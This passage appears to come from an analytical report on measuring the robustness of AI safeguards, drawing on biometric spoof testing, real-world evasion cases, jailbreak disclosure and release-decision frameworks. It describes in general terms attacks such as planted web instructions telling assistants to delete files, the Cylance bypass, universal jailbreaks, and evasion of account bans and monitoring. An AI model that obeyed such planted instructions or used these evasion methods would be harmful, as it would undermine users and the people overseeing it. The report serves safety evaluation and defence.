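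In *LivDet 2017 Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition 2017* (2018), the best detector classified about 95% of samples correctly, and the organisers called the task an "arms-race problem". In *LivDet2023 -- Fingerprint Liveness Detection Competition* (2023), competitors had no examples of fakes to train on, and their detectors accepted close to 50% of the fakes on average. The organisers' comparison to a coin toss is fair for the fakes but not for live fingers, which the detectors wrongly rejected at an acceptable rate.

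The difference between 5% and 50% overstates the effect of missing examples. The 2017 figure is for the best entry and includes errors on both live fingers and fakes, while the 2023 figure is an average over entries and includes only errors on fakes. The two contests also used different data. Isolating the effect would require testing the same detector, at the same setting, on known and unknown species.

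Detectors can also differ widely on the same test. In another set of results from 2023, the entry with the lowest APCER, 7.2%, rejected only 0.05% of live fingers. The entry with the highest, 60.7%, also rejected 38.8% of live fingers. A buyer therefore needs results for the particular product, because a typical figure for the technology could be several times too high or too low.

The same results show why it matters whether a laboratory tests the detector alone or the whole system. One entry's detector let through 32.9% of fakes, but the whole system accepted only 12.7%, because a fake also has to match the enrolled finger. FIDO tests the whole system, so its result no longer applies if a manufacturer keeps the detector but replaces the software that compares fingerprints.

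Experts disagree about how good spoof detection has become. Allgrove, comparing presentation attack detection with the much newer injection detection, describes it as "fairly mature at this point and effective these days". Schuckers, who edits FIDO's requirements, concluded in June 2026 that presentation attack detection is "still not a solved problem". Both views are consistent with detectors working well on familiar species, but the 2023 result supports Schuckers on new ones.

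### Using a certificate in an acceptance decision

A face system with a FIDO certificate has withstood most attacks with printed photographs and the other Level A and B species in its test. A company that expects only opportunistic thieves might reasonably accept that certificate. A bank whose customers could attract experts with silicone masks also needs Level C tests, because the certificate doesn't cover those attacks.

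The common procedure also makes products easier to compare. Every laboratory uses the same number of species, volunteers and attempts, and FIDO checks that the species are roughly equivalent between laboratories. Small differences in their scores still mean little. ISO/IEC warns that another tester may get a higher or lower rate with the same species, and that laboratories may not be able to reproduce each other's results. A buyer shouldn't assume that a product that scored 3% at one laboratory is safer than one that scored 5% at another.

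ISO/IEC adds that even slight hardware or software changes can make earlier measurements useless. A vendor who retrains a learned detector on a new kind of fake therefore faces the same problem as vendors with Common Criteria certificates and needs a laboratory to repeat the test.

FIDO could learn more about how well detectors handle unknown species by withholding some recipes. If a laboratory kept two of the 14 species secret and reported their results separately, a large gap between those results and the rest would show that the detector had learned particular recipes. The laboratory would have to replace the secret species once vendors learned about them.

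The worst-species rule would also suit language models. An evaluator could group jailbreaks by how attackers make them, for instance by encoding a request or spreading it over several turns, and require the model to pass on every group. The limit for the worst group would have to be far lower than the 7% used for biometrics, because anyone can copy a published jailbreak, whereas an attacker needs a new fake finger for each victim.

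## Evidence from systems in use

Once a model is in use, its operator can learn which methods attackers prefer and how often they try. Laboratory tests can't supply this information because the testers choose the attacks, whether gelatin fingers on a fingerprint reader or jailbreaks on a language model. But the operator notices only some of the attacks on a model in use, and outsiders usually hear of even fewer.

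### Spam, phishing and an evasion contest

Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, compared academic attacks with those companies had seen and concluded that real attackers mostly use simple tactics. Their evidence predates the wide use of chatbots and comes largely from three cases.

Facebook had four layers of defence against spam, and the classifier that examined a post's content was the last. The earlier layers looked for automated activity, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual behaviour. In laboratory studies, an attacker often sends a classifier thousands of queries and studies each answer. Facebook's first layer would block much of that traffic, and a blocked spammer typically can't tell which layer was responsible. Testing the classifier alone would therefore make the whole system look easier to beat than it was.

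A security company's phishing detector provided more direct evidence of what attackers do. It used image classifiers to recognise logos and login forms on web pages that imitate well-known companies. In July 2022 it passed 9,174 pages that it could not classify confidently to human analysts. Apruzzese and colleagues studied these pages, and two of them looked through 4,600 before finding 100 that might be adversarial examples. On those 100 pages, attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, or had altered or omitted company names. Phishers have used such tricks for decades. They have little in common with gradient search, although the researchers could not rule out that someone had used it.

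This sample contains only pages on which the detector was uncertain. An adversarial example can make a model confidently wrong, and a page that did so would have passed as harmless without reaching the analysts. The results are therefore good evidence that simple tricks are common and sometimes work, but weak evidence that sophisticated ones are rare.

In a 2021 contest, participants altered ten phishing pages to get them past seven detectors without changing how the pages looked. Four teams got every page past every detector. The two people on the winning team used only 320 queries but finished on the last of the 42 days, partly because they waited to see what their rivals did. One person took third place with 608 queries in 12 days. The fourth team used 9,982 queries, probably automated ones that needed little human effort. The number of queries can therefore be a poor guide to the time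 and skill an attack takes, which matter more to a criminal.

### When attacks are frequent enough to matter

Operators need to know how often attacks occur because robust models are usually less accurate on ordinary inputs. Raff, Benaroch and Farris, in *You Don’t Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, argue that most companies should not build one, and offer a break-even rule. Suppose an ordinary model has accuracy A, and attacks make up a share p of its inputs and always succeed. Suppose also that a robust model errs on attacks no more often than on other inputs. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is worth using if its loss of accuracy is smaller than

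A × p

If a model is 95% accurate and 1% of its inputs are attacks, the robust model can be at most 0.95 percentage points less accurate, so its accuracy must be at least 94.05%. If a successful attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary error, the limit rises to about 8.7 points.

The rule leaves out the extra cost of training a robust model, which is a further reason against using one. It also treats p as fixed. If attacks on the ordinary model always succeed, other attackers will hear about it and p will rise, so an operator who measured p in a month with few attacks may have chosen the wrong model.

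### Recent reports of prompt injection and jailbreaks

Published evidence of real attacks on language models is still limited. Coker (2026) reports in *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* that OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of software security risks, still ranks prompt injection as the most dangerous threat to language models.

Google searched an archive of the public web for planted instructions and found that malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Google attributed most of what it found to individual website authors running experiments or pranks, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Studies Prompt Injection Attacks Against AI Agents Browsing the Web*. Some pages told AI assistants to delete all the files on the user's machine, but Google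 thought this was unlikely to work. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found the same templates on several domains, which suggests organised tools. Underhill (2026) reports in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* that criminals were developing such tools by August 2026.

The 32% refers to planted text, not to assistants that obeyed it. The search began by matching known patterns, according to thenote.app's *AI threats in the wild*, so it could easily miss instructions in unfamiliar wording. It also covered a public web archive, which doesn't include the private emails where an attacker would plant instructions for an email assistant.

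Reports of jailbreaks are mostly individual cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members in jailbreaking and that Russian cybercriminals have used jailbreaks. They also report that the US government shut off access to Claude Fable 5 within days of its launch because of an alleged jailbreak for hacking. FAR.AI's 1,500 attacks had produced no universal jailbreak in Fable 5, but the alleged jailbreak was narrow. An acceptance criterion based only on universal jailbreaks would have missed it.

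### The Cylance bypass

Cylance PROTECT, an antivirus product owned by BlackBerry, used a neural network to classify programs as malicious or harmless. The company had claimed that AI could predict attacks "by weeks, months, or even years", according to *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'* (Loeb, 2019).

In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security company in Sydney, reported that Cylance's antivirus model was strongly biased in favour of a particular online game. When they added text from the game to malicious programs, the model usually classified them as harmless. The work took about a week, according to SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*. The method worked on all ten of the leading malicious programs of May 2019 and on close to 90% of a sample of 384. In Cylance's own tests it worked 50%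 of the time, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). The center, which coordinates the disclosure of software flaws, said that even an unsophisticated attacker could use the method.

The researchers published without warning Cylance because they did not consider the bypass a software vulnerability. Loeb called this irresponsible. Cylance responded within three days. It added checks for tampering, strengthened the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features easiest to manipulate. It then sent the patch to customers automatically and called the problem "fully remediated".

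The CERT Coordination Center was less confident. It expected the patch to stop the text that Skylight had used and to make similar attacks harder, but it thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering". It advised customers to add other layers of detection. Cylance's quick repair is good evidence that it could respond to a published attack, but finding out whether the repaired model was robust would have required searching for a new attack, as with the patched versions of KataGo.

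Cylance's operating record could not have shown whether criminals had used the trick before July 2019, because the product would have raised no alarm about a malicious file it classified as harmless.

### Proven in use

Engineers who build safety systems, such as a controller that shuts down an overheating reactor, have formal rules for using an operating record as evidence. Under IEC 61508, they can accept an existing component that was not developed to the standard if it is "proven in use".

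The required record depends on the safety integrity level, or SIL, which runs from 1 to 4. For a function that operates continuously, SIL 2 covers dangerous failure rates between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶ per hour. Analog Devices' *The Math Behind Proven in Use* explains that the standard uses the stricter end of this range. With no failures and 95% confidence, the required operating time is

3.0 / 10⁻⁷ = 30 million hours

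This is the rule of three again. In *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) use the more lenient end and get 3 million hours. Ten thousand devices running continuously would accumulate 30 million hours in about four months. A chatbot that a million people use for an hour a day would reach that total in a month.

A popular chatbot would therefore easily reach the required number of hours, but it would fail the other conditions. The 61508 Association's *Proven-in-Use Policy* (2023) also requires a formal system that separates safe failures from dangerous ones, records of every firmware revision, and evidence that the new application is clearly comparable to the old one. Even when these conditions are met, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2016) limits proven-in-use claims for existing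 software to SIL 1 and SIL 2.

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must have a distribution *identical* to that of past ones. They give the example of software that stops doing its normal job when a particular combination of inputs switches on a maintenance mode. The combination never occurs in the operating history, so the history looks perfect, but a new user whose data occasionally includes it will see failures. A malicious insider who knew the combination could cause failures almost continually.

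In another of their examples, a developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on GPS signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the program soon stopped working as intended. Years of ordinary use might never have revealed the dependence.

Even a small change in the inputs can invalidate the record. If a share δ of the inputs changes, the failure rate can rise by as much as δ. Suppose a chatbot's safeguards handle 10 million requests without a failure, which gives an upper bound of 3 in 10 million on the failure rate. If somebody then discovers a jailbreak that works half the time, and it appears in one request in 1,000, the failure rate rises to one in 2,000, more than 1,600 times the bound.

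An attacker makes such changes on purpose. A proven-in-use argument can therefore support a claim about accidental failures, or about an old attack that people keep trying and the operator keeps checking for, but not a claim about attackers who switch to a new method.

### Why a record may be quiet

The number of incidents that the public hears about is roughly

attempts × success rate × share detected × share disclosed

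Two models can have the same number of publicly known incidents even if attackers have succeeded many more times against one than the other. Suppose attackers make 10,000 attempts against one model and 1% succeed. If the developer detects 5% of those 100 successes and discloses one in five of the ones it detects, the public hears of one incident. Suppose attackers also make 20 attempts against another model and one (5%) succeeds. If its developer detects and discloses that success, the public again hears of one incident.

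Attackers may have ignored a model because it is new or gives access to nothing valuable. That can change quickly if a company connects it to customers' bank accounts.

Successful attacks are also hard to detect. Ladkin and Littlewood require perfect failure detection before anyone applies the statistics. Analog Devices points out that users tolerate software glitches and often don't report them. With a jailbreak, the user who sees the failure wanted it to happen and has good reason not to report it. Once people have downloaded a model's weights, they can run it where the developer can't observe it.

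Developers who detect an attack may not disclose it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warn that companies may avoid documenting their models' risks, because plaintiffs could use the documents to show negligence.

Public databases have these gaps too. In August 2022 the AI Incident Database held more than 1,600 reports, but Apruzzese and colleagues' searches returned only two results for "evasion" and six for "adversarial machine learning". In *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, Piao, Li and Woods (2025) examined 1,130 incidents from the same database and found that most involved content safety, such as harmful output, rather than technical vulnerabilities. One possible reason is that anyone can report an offensive answer, whereas an evaded filter leaves little for a journalist to see.

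### Reporting channels for broken safeguards

Outside researchers can fill some of these gaps if they have somewhere to report what they find. Software companies commonly run a vulnerability disclosure programme, which accepts reports and offers some legal protection, or a bug bounty, which also pays for reports. Since 1988, the CERT Coordination Center has handled reports of flaws that affect several companies. Traditionally, researchers keep a flaw secret for a few months while the vendor repairs it, and then publish the details.

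In *From bugs to bypasses* (2025), the UK AI Security Institute and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered how well public programmes for reporting bypasses suit AI safeguards. They broadly welcomed such programmes, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They advised developers to define the scope clearly, deal with weaknesses found in internal reviews before launch, and make reports easy to track and reproduce. They also warned that sorting reports takes considerable work and that a programme does not by itself make a model safer.

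Some open questions about jailbreaks concern how learned models differ from ordinary software. A jailbreak's severity is hard to rate without knowing how people will use the model, and the same jailbreak may work on several companies' models. According to CSET, flaws in learned models are often harder to identify precisely than software bugs, though they can be easy to exploit. Unlike many software bugs, a jailbreak can't be fixed by correcting a faulty line of code.

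Piao and colleagues found that in 2025, 36% of 264 AI vendors offered no way to report a vulnerability, and only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Prompt injection was in scope in 71% of the cases the researchers examined, but jailbreaking was in scope in only 27%.

In August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave complained that the channels for reporting jailbreaks were still inconsistent and restrictive. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments. Of the leading developers, they write, only OpenAI and Anthropic offer a concrete route. Both require researchers who report jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons to join a bounty programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic's agreement covers even jailbreaks the company has already fixed. The developers also grade the reports themselves, using criteria that researchers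 can't see. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak, with evidence that the model had given instructions for a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply.

Google has argued that disclosure programmes are unsuitable for jailbreaks because jailbreaks take long-term work across disciplines to fix. Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, since some methods can block a whole class of jailbreaks given a few examples. They accept that a dangerous jailbreak must be kept secret until the developer has fixed it, but see no reason to keep it secret permanently.

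Anthropic's channel for reporting hacking jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing an agreement, tell other affected developers, and publish once they have agreed on the timing with Anthropic. Anthropic does not pay for reports. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems to the CERT Coordination Center.

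These restrictions limit what a buyer can infer from a developer's silence. If the researchers who broke a model have all signed permanent nondisclosure agreements, the buyer may find no public jailbreaks even though the developer knows of many.

### Monitoring data that an acceptance rule could require

Google's security team writes that prompt injection is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on", as Gavish (2026) puts it in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*. An acceptance rule could therefore make approval depend on data that the developer supplies after release, and set out in advance which results would trigger a reassessment. The developer could report:

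- the number of requests handled by each version of the model and its safeguards, with the date of every change
- detected attempts and successes, grouped by method, with new methods listed separately
- every outside report, including those the developer rejected, with its severity and the time taken to fix the problem
- an estimate of how many successful attacks the monitoring misses

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose that an independent body publish, for each model, how often jailbreaks occur, how severe they are, and how long they take to fix. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act offers a precedent for urgent cases. According to Assured (2025), it requires actively exploited vulnerabilities in digital products to be reported to regulators within 24 hours.

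Fault seeding can estimate how many attacks the monitoring team misses. The developer's testers would get harmless imitations of successful jailbreaks through the live system without telling the team, then count how many it notices. As with bugs planted in software, the estimate will be too low if the imitations are easier to notice than real attacks.

Reviewers should also read a random sample of the conversations that the safeguards allowed, which would avoid the blind spot in the phishing study. If they read 3,000 and find no successful attack, the rule of three gives an upper bound of one in 1,000 on the rate of successful attacks. On a service with 10 million conversations a day, that rate could still mean 10,000 successful attacks a day. A random sample can reveal a common attack that the monitoring misses, but finding a rare one also requires targeted searches and reports from outside.

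## Combining evidence into a release decision

A developer about to release a model may have a red team's report, a benchmark score, the results of a bounty and a plan for monitoring. These come in different units, such as hours, percentages and dollars, and none measures harm. Someone has to work out how much harm the evidence implies and compare it with how much is acceptable.

### The AI Security Institute's five steps

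The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides this work into five steps:

1. State what the safeguards must prevent and which attackers they must stop.
2. List the safeguards. Some stop the model from giving harmful answers, some keep attackers from using the model at all, and some keep the others effective over time.
3. Collect evidence that the safeguards work, for example from red teams, fixed test sets and automated attacks. Outsiders should either collect this evidence or assess it.
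4. Plan regular reassessments, since new jailbreaks will appear.
5. Decide whether the evidence and the plan are sufficient, write down why, and let outsiders criticise the reasoning.

The fifth step is the hardest because the five steps don't specify how much evidence is enough. If a red team needs 30 hours to find a jailbreak, whether that is acceptable depends on how many attackers would give up sooner.

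### An example safety case

*An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could answer that question. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The paper's example covers an imaginary assistant that, without safeguards, could help novices cause large-scale harm. A novice here is someone with little relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend.

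The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the expected harm of a certain kind above a threshold T, which might be a number of deaths or a sum of money per year. Three other claims support it:

- The assistant can add significantly to this harm only by helping novices along one particular route.
- As long as the safeguards operate and the developer follows its own procedures, the added harm along that route stays below T.
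- The safeguards will stay in place for as long as the model is in use.

Most of the evidence concerns the middle claim, and gathering it starts with a red team. Experts write a set of requests that a novice on this route would need answered. Each red-teamer tries to get the answers, and the developer plots the number of requests answered against the hours spent. An answer scores between 0 and 1, where 1 means it is as helpful as the answer the assistant gives without safeguards.

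Clymer and colleagues try to make the red team's task easier than a novice's, so that the estimate errs towards overstating the risk. Red-teamers can reword requests, split them up and start with the easiest ones. They can use anything a novice could, including jailbreaks sold online. They earn a bonus for succeeding and own no shares in the developer, since a shareholder might prefer the model to pass.

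### Testing account bans separately

Account bans slow attackers down, but enforcing them during a test would make red-teamers spend their time opening new accounts instead of looking for jailbreaks. Clymer and colleagues therefore suggest telling red-teamers when the system would have banned them and adding a time penalty to their score. A separate team measures how long it takes to get a new account past the identity checks. Experts then adjust that measurement for illegal methods the team can't try, such as using stolen documents.

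Suppose a red-teamer spends 200 hours getting the requests answered and would have been banned 15 times. If the other team finds that replacing each banned account takes 20 hours, the total effort is 200 + 15 × 20 = 500 hours. Bans add 300 of those hours, more than the filters and the model's refusals together.

The schedule for updating safeguards needs a similar adjustment. The hypothetical developer retrains its safeguards on newly found jailbreaks every 24 hours. A novice can use only a few answers a day, but a red-teamer with a working jailbreak could get answers to every request on the list before the next update. During the test, the developer therefore updates the safeguards after every three answered requests or after 24 hours, whichever comes first.

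### The uplift model

An uplift model estimates how much extra harm people would cause because the assistant is available. Clymer and colleagues calculate the expected harm per year as

R = aD ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

Here a is the number of attempts per year, D is the damage from a successful attempt, f(t) describes how much time novices are willing to spend, and p(t) is the chance that an attempt lasting t hours succeeds. The developer calculates R for a world without the assistant and for a world with the safeguarded assistant, and the difference is the uplift.

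Experts estimate a, D and f, as well as p without the assistant. Tests of the model's capabilities help them estimate p for an assistant without safeguards. The red team's results then shift this curve to the right. For example, if a novice would need 300 hours with the unprotected assistant to reach a given chance of success, and getting the same answers past the safeguards takes another 200 hours, the novice needs 500 hours to reach that chance with the safeguards in place.

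The following example is invented. Suppose 1,000 novices a year start a harmful project, and the share still working on it after t hours is e^(−t/200), so about half give up within 139 hours. A novice who finishes has a 1% chance of success, and each success does $1 billion of damage. Finishing takes 1,000 hours without the assistant and 400 hours with it, plus any time spent evading its safeguards.

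| Assistant | Total hours needed | Novices who finish | Expected harm per year | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 6.7 | $67 million | – |
| 500 hours of evasion | 900 | 11.1 | $111 million | $44 million |
| 300 hours of evasion | 700 | 30.2 | $302 million | $235 million |
| 100 hours of evasion | 500 | 82.1 | $821 million | $754 million |
| No safeguards | 400 | 135.3 | $1,353 million | $1,286 million |

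If T is $50 million, the developer can release the assistant only if evasion takes at least about 500 hours. Safeguards that take 100 hours to evade deter about 53 of the 135 novices who would finish with an unprotected assistant, which is far too few to allow release.

The real model also allows for the possibility that a novice who gets only some of the answers may still succeed. It assumes, for example, that attempts are independent and that novices make the same requests in the same order with or without safeguards. Clymer and colleagues admit that these assumptions are partly false, but argue that a developer can choose each assumption so that it overstates the risk.

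### Premises that an unknown attack would overturn

In the invented example, an unknown attack could make the 500-hour estimate wrong in several ways.

The safety case assumes that red-teamers are on average more competent than novices, which is probably true. But if an expert publishes a jailbreak that the red team missed, a novice can copy it without being competent. If evasion takes almost no time, the uplift rises to $1,286 million, about 26 times the threshold.

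If someone finds a way around the bans that cuts the time to get a new account from 20 hours to one, total evasion time falls to 215 hours and the uplift rises to about $395 million, even though the filters work as well as before.

If an attacker can get the same help through requests that the experts left out, the red team's curve describes the wrong task. For example, a novice might get the information by asking a series of harmless-looking questions about laboratory equipment.

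The developer also has to extrapolate the red team's curve beyond the hours tested, usually as a smooth trend. But a universal jailbreak makes the curve jump, because one discovery unlocks nearly every remaining request, and the earlier part of the curve may show no sign that a jump is coming.

Clymer and colleagues expect safeguards to weaken after release, since far more people will be looking for jailbreaks and sharing them. In their plan, the developer releases the assistant only if its estimated risk is below the threshold T, and then keeps testing it for as long as it is in use. Red-teamers can search for months and buy jailbreaks on black markets. The developer corrects any dangerous deployment within one month, and restricts access to the assistant if it can't repair the safeguards in time.

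To check whether a month is soon enough, they simulated a universal jailbreak that suddenly makes every safeguard useless. With their example parameters, the risk took three months to exceed T because novices still need time to complete their projects. In the invented example, 400 hours of work at 40 hours a week takes ten weeks. A novice who started when the jailbreak appeared would therefore not finish within the month, but one who was already most of the way through might.

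This reply is persuasive for slow projects, provided the developer notices the attack. The month needed to respond begins when the developer identifies the problem, not when the attack appears, so with three months available, the developer has two to notice it. The developer would probably hear of a published jailbreak in that time, but might not hear of one that a criminal group keeps secret. Clymer and colleagues suggest that a bug bounty could provide the continuous testing. However, bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak in one version of Constitutional Classifiers that outside experts broke, so a bounty may not give the warning the argument depends on.

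The simulation also assumes that the jailbreak doesn't change how many people try. News of a working method could easily attract people who wouldn't otherwise have tried.

Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that the argument is hard to make when an attacker needs only a few answers or can do the damage in days, and they leave such fast threats as an open problem. Hacking is the obvious example, because an AI agent can attack a system within hours. A month's delay would not help there, so the developer has to rely on evidence gathered before release and on safeguards that block attacks automatically.

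### Criteria at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind

None of these companies publishes a calculation like this with a numerical threshold for release. The table summarises their main criteria for safeguards against misuse. The entry for Google DeepMind describes its 2025 framework.

| Developer | Criterion | Numerical pass mark | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, plus other protections | none | chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
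| OpenAI | safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | none | company leadership, advised by an internal group |
| Google DeepMind | an adequate safety case for each listed dangerous capability | none | a corporate governance body |

The comparison with earlier filters comes closest of these to a measurable bar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, applies this comparison to models that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical or biological weapons. An outsider could test both sets of filters with the same attacks and compare the results. But the bar doesn't rise as attackers improve. If a new attack easily defeats the earlier filters, later ones could fail almost as badly and still be "at least as robust".

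Anthropic also recommends a broader standard for the whole industry, under which a developer would make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. It expects to meet this standard for chemical and biological weapons, but says it can't guarantee doing so against "continually adaptive attackers". It publishes its reasoning in risk reports every three to six months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, make the final decision and then inform the board and an oversight trust. If the case for release depends heavily on the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the trust must also approve it.

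Anthropic's policy sets one goal that other evaluators could adopt. The company plans to have an internal red team that is better at finding jailbreaks than all its bounty participants combined before its models can fully automate or dramatically speed up AI research. This goal tests how well the red team generates attacks, and the company could measure that by having both groups attack the same system.

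OpenAI distinguishes "High" capability, which could make existing routes to severe harm easier, from "Critical" capability, which could create new ones. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, it doesn't deploy a model with High capability until it has sufficiently minimised the risks, and a model with Critical capability needs safeguards even during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the safeguards and makes recommendations, and OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

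AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High standard "super vague", because "sufficiently" minimising a risk would be the right requirement at any level of danger. The release of GPT-6 Astra shows how much the standard leaves to judgement. OpenAI announced in August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical hacking capability in Astra. Critical capability includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. OpenAI delayed parts of the release, strengthened the safeguards, and judged them sufficient on 1 September.

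OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in the company's tests of hacking jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave no pass mark, so nobody outside the company can tell whether 85% would also have been sufficient. The figure also covers only part of the defence, because Astra has separate filters and monitoring, and OpenAI limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

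OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests that bear more directly on unknown attacks. Half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used in training. Adaptive attackers, also kept out of training, probed the model over several turns. In a test with n attempts, the model passed only if it resisted all n. Astra did better than earlier models on these tests, which is good evidence that its training helped against unfamiliar attacks. However, OpenAI ran the tests without the production filters, so they don't measure the robustness of the whole system.

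Under the 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, a model with a listed dangerous capability becomes generally available only after a corporate governance body finds its safety case adequate. This resembles the institute's fifth step, but outsiders need to see the safety case to judge it. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a 2025 post on the AI Lab Watch blog, found almost no information about safeguards in DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. The post described OpenAI's and Anthropic's evidence as decent, though not a full safety case.

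All three companies have also allowed for weaker safeguards if competitors don't adopt comparable ones. A model could therefore meet its developer's criterion with protections that would not have met it a year earlier.

OpenAI's criteria are likely to change soon. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) promises a revised framework, and its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star". The second paper concerns whether to continue training a model rather than whether to release it.

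Each company that profits from a release also employs the people who approve it. Governments have had no established way to object. When officials doubted the safeguards on Claude Fable, they raised their concerns informally, according to SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment*.

### GovAI's proposed standard

GovAI proposed a common standard in 2026 that would make developers' safeguards against biological misuse easier to compare. Its seven recommendations fall under four principles:

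- **Comparability.** Developers would use shared benchmarks and report results for each kind of biological risk, along with how often the model refuses harmless requests. They would also report how easily attackers can bypass the safeguards and how capable the model remains when they do.
- **Deployment conditions.** Developers would report on each major version of the service separately, because the same model may have different safeguards for different customers or on different platforms.
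- **Change over time.** Requirements would become stricter as a model becomes more helpful to attackers, even within one capability level. Developers would also explain how they reassess the safeguards after new findings.
- **Legitimate research.** Vetted scientists could have fewer restrictions, with additional oversight in return.

Reporting how capable a model remains after a jailbreak would supply missing information, because some jailbreaks, like those tried on Claude Opus 4, also make the model much less capable. Buyers often see a single result for a model sold in several versions, so separate results for each version of the service would help them.

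GovAI also sketches composite "safeguard levels", which would combine results for the model, access controls and monitoring to indicate which attackers a deployment's safeguards can withstand. If the level were an average, strong monitoring could offset a filter that anyone can bypass. If the weakest part determined the level, as the worst species does in biometric certification, monitoring that catches what the filter misses would not raise it. It would be better to attack the whole deployment and use the results for each part to explain the outcome.

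### Laws and technical standards

Public rules give little guidance on how much robustness is enough. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. These systems must resist outsiders who try to alter their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks such as poisoned training data and adversarial examples.

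Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to resist attacks, whether or not the method is already known. Detection and response are the most useful measures against an attack nobody foresaw. But the article sets no minimum robust accuracy or maximum attack success rate. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties until December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists, and until August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover.

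The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are drafting a cybersecurity standard, prEN 18282, to support Article 15. Once the EU formally adopts such a standard, authorities presume that systems following it meet the legal requirements it covers. The drafters' choices will therefore largely determine what "appropriate" means in practice, including whether developers have to test with adaptive attacks.

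The ISO/IEC 24029 series covers the robustness of neural networks. Part 1, from 2021, surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods of assessing it. Part 2, from 2023, explains how to use formal methods to prove a property over a defined set of inputs. Such a proof holds however an attacker searches that set, but it doesn't cover attacks that use inputs outside it. The standard leaves the evaluator to choose the set and the pass mark, so a developer's claim to have followed the standard means little unless the developer also states those choices.

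NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework recommends evaluating a system's security and resilience and monitoring the system after release, but it lets each organisation decide how much risk to tolerate. NIST's taxonomy of attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, describes defences and their weaknesses but doesn't set a pass mark either. FIDO is unusual in setting numerical limits for biometric products.

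### Fixed thresholds and case-by-case arguments

People who favour numerical thresholds want decisions that outsiders can check. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* argues that thresholds on measured effectiveness would make release and access decisions transparent. A threshold also makes it harder for a company to lower its standards when a release is near, and buyers can use it to compare suppliers.

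Developers may also optimize for a fixed threshold. If the rule required a model to refuse 95% of a known set of jailbreaks, a developer could pass by training on similar ones, or by making the model refuse so much that it became useless to biology students. A limit on refusals of harmless requests prevents the second tactic, and keeping test items secret makes it harder to train on the test. But the test still contains only attacks somebody has already thought of. The *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes measuring safeguards' resistance to novel attacks as an active research area.

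Anthropic's experience is a reason to doubt that detailed rules can last. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* says the company's first policy, from 2023, tied capability levels to required protections and committed the company to pause if it couldn't provide them. By 2024, Anthropic had dropped some fixed testing rules, including a sixfold safety margin for further scaling, because it found that specific methods could become outdated. For future models, the company now considers a fixed list of controls "overly rigid" and prefers to specify what a developer has to argue. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a personal post about the change, says some people will probably be upset by the move away from "hard commitments", but points out that Anthropic could always revise its policy.

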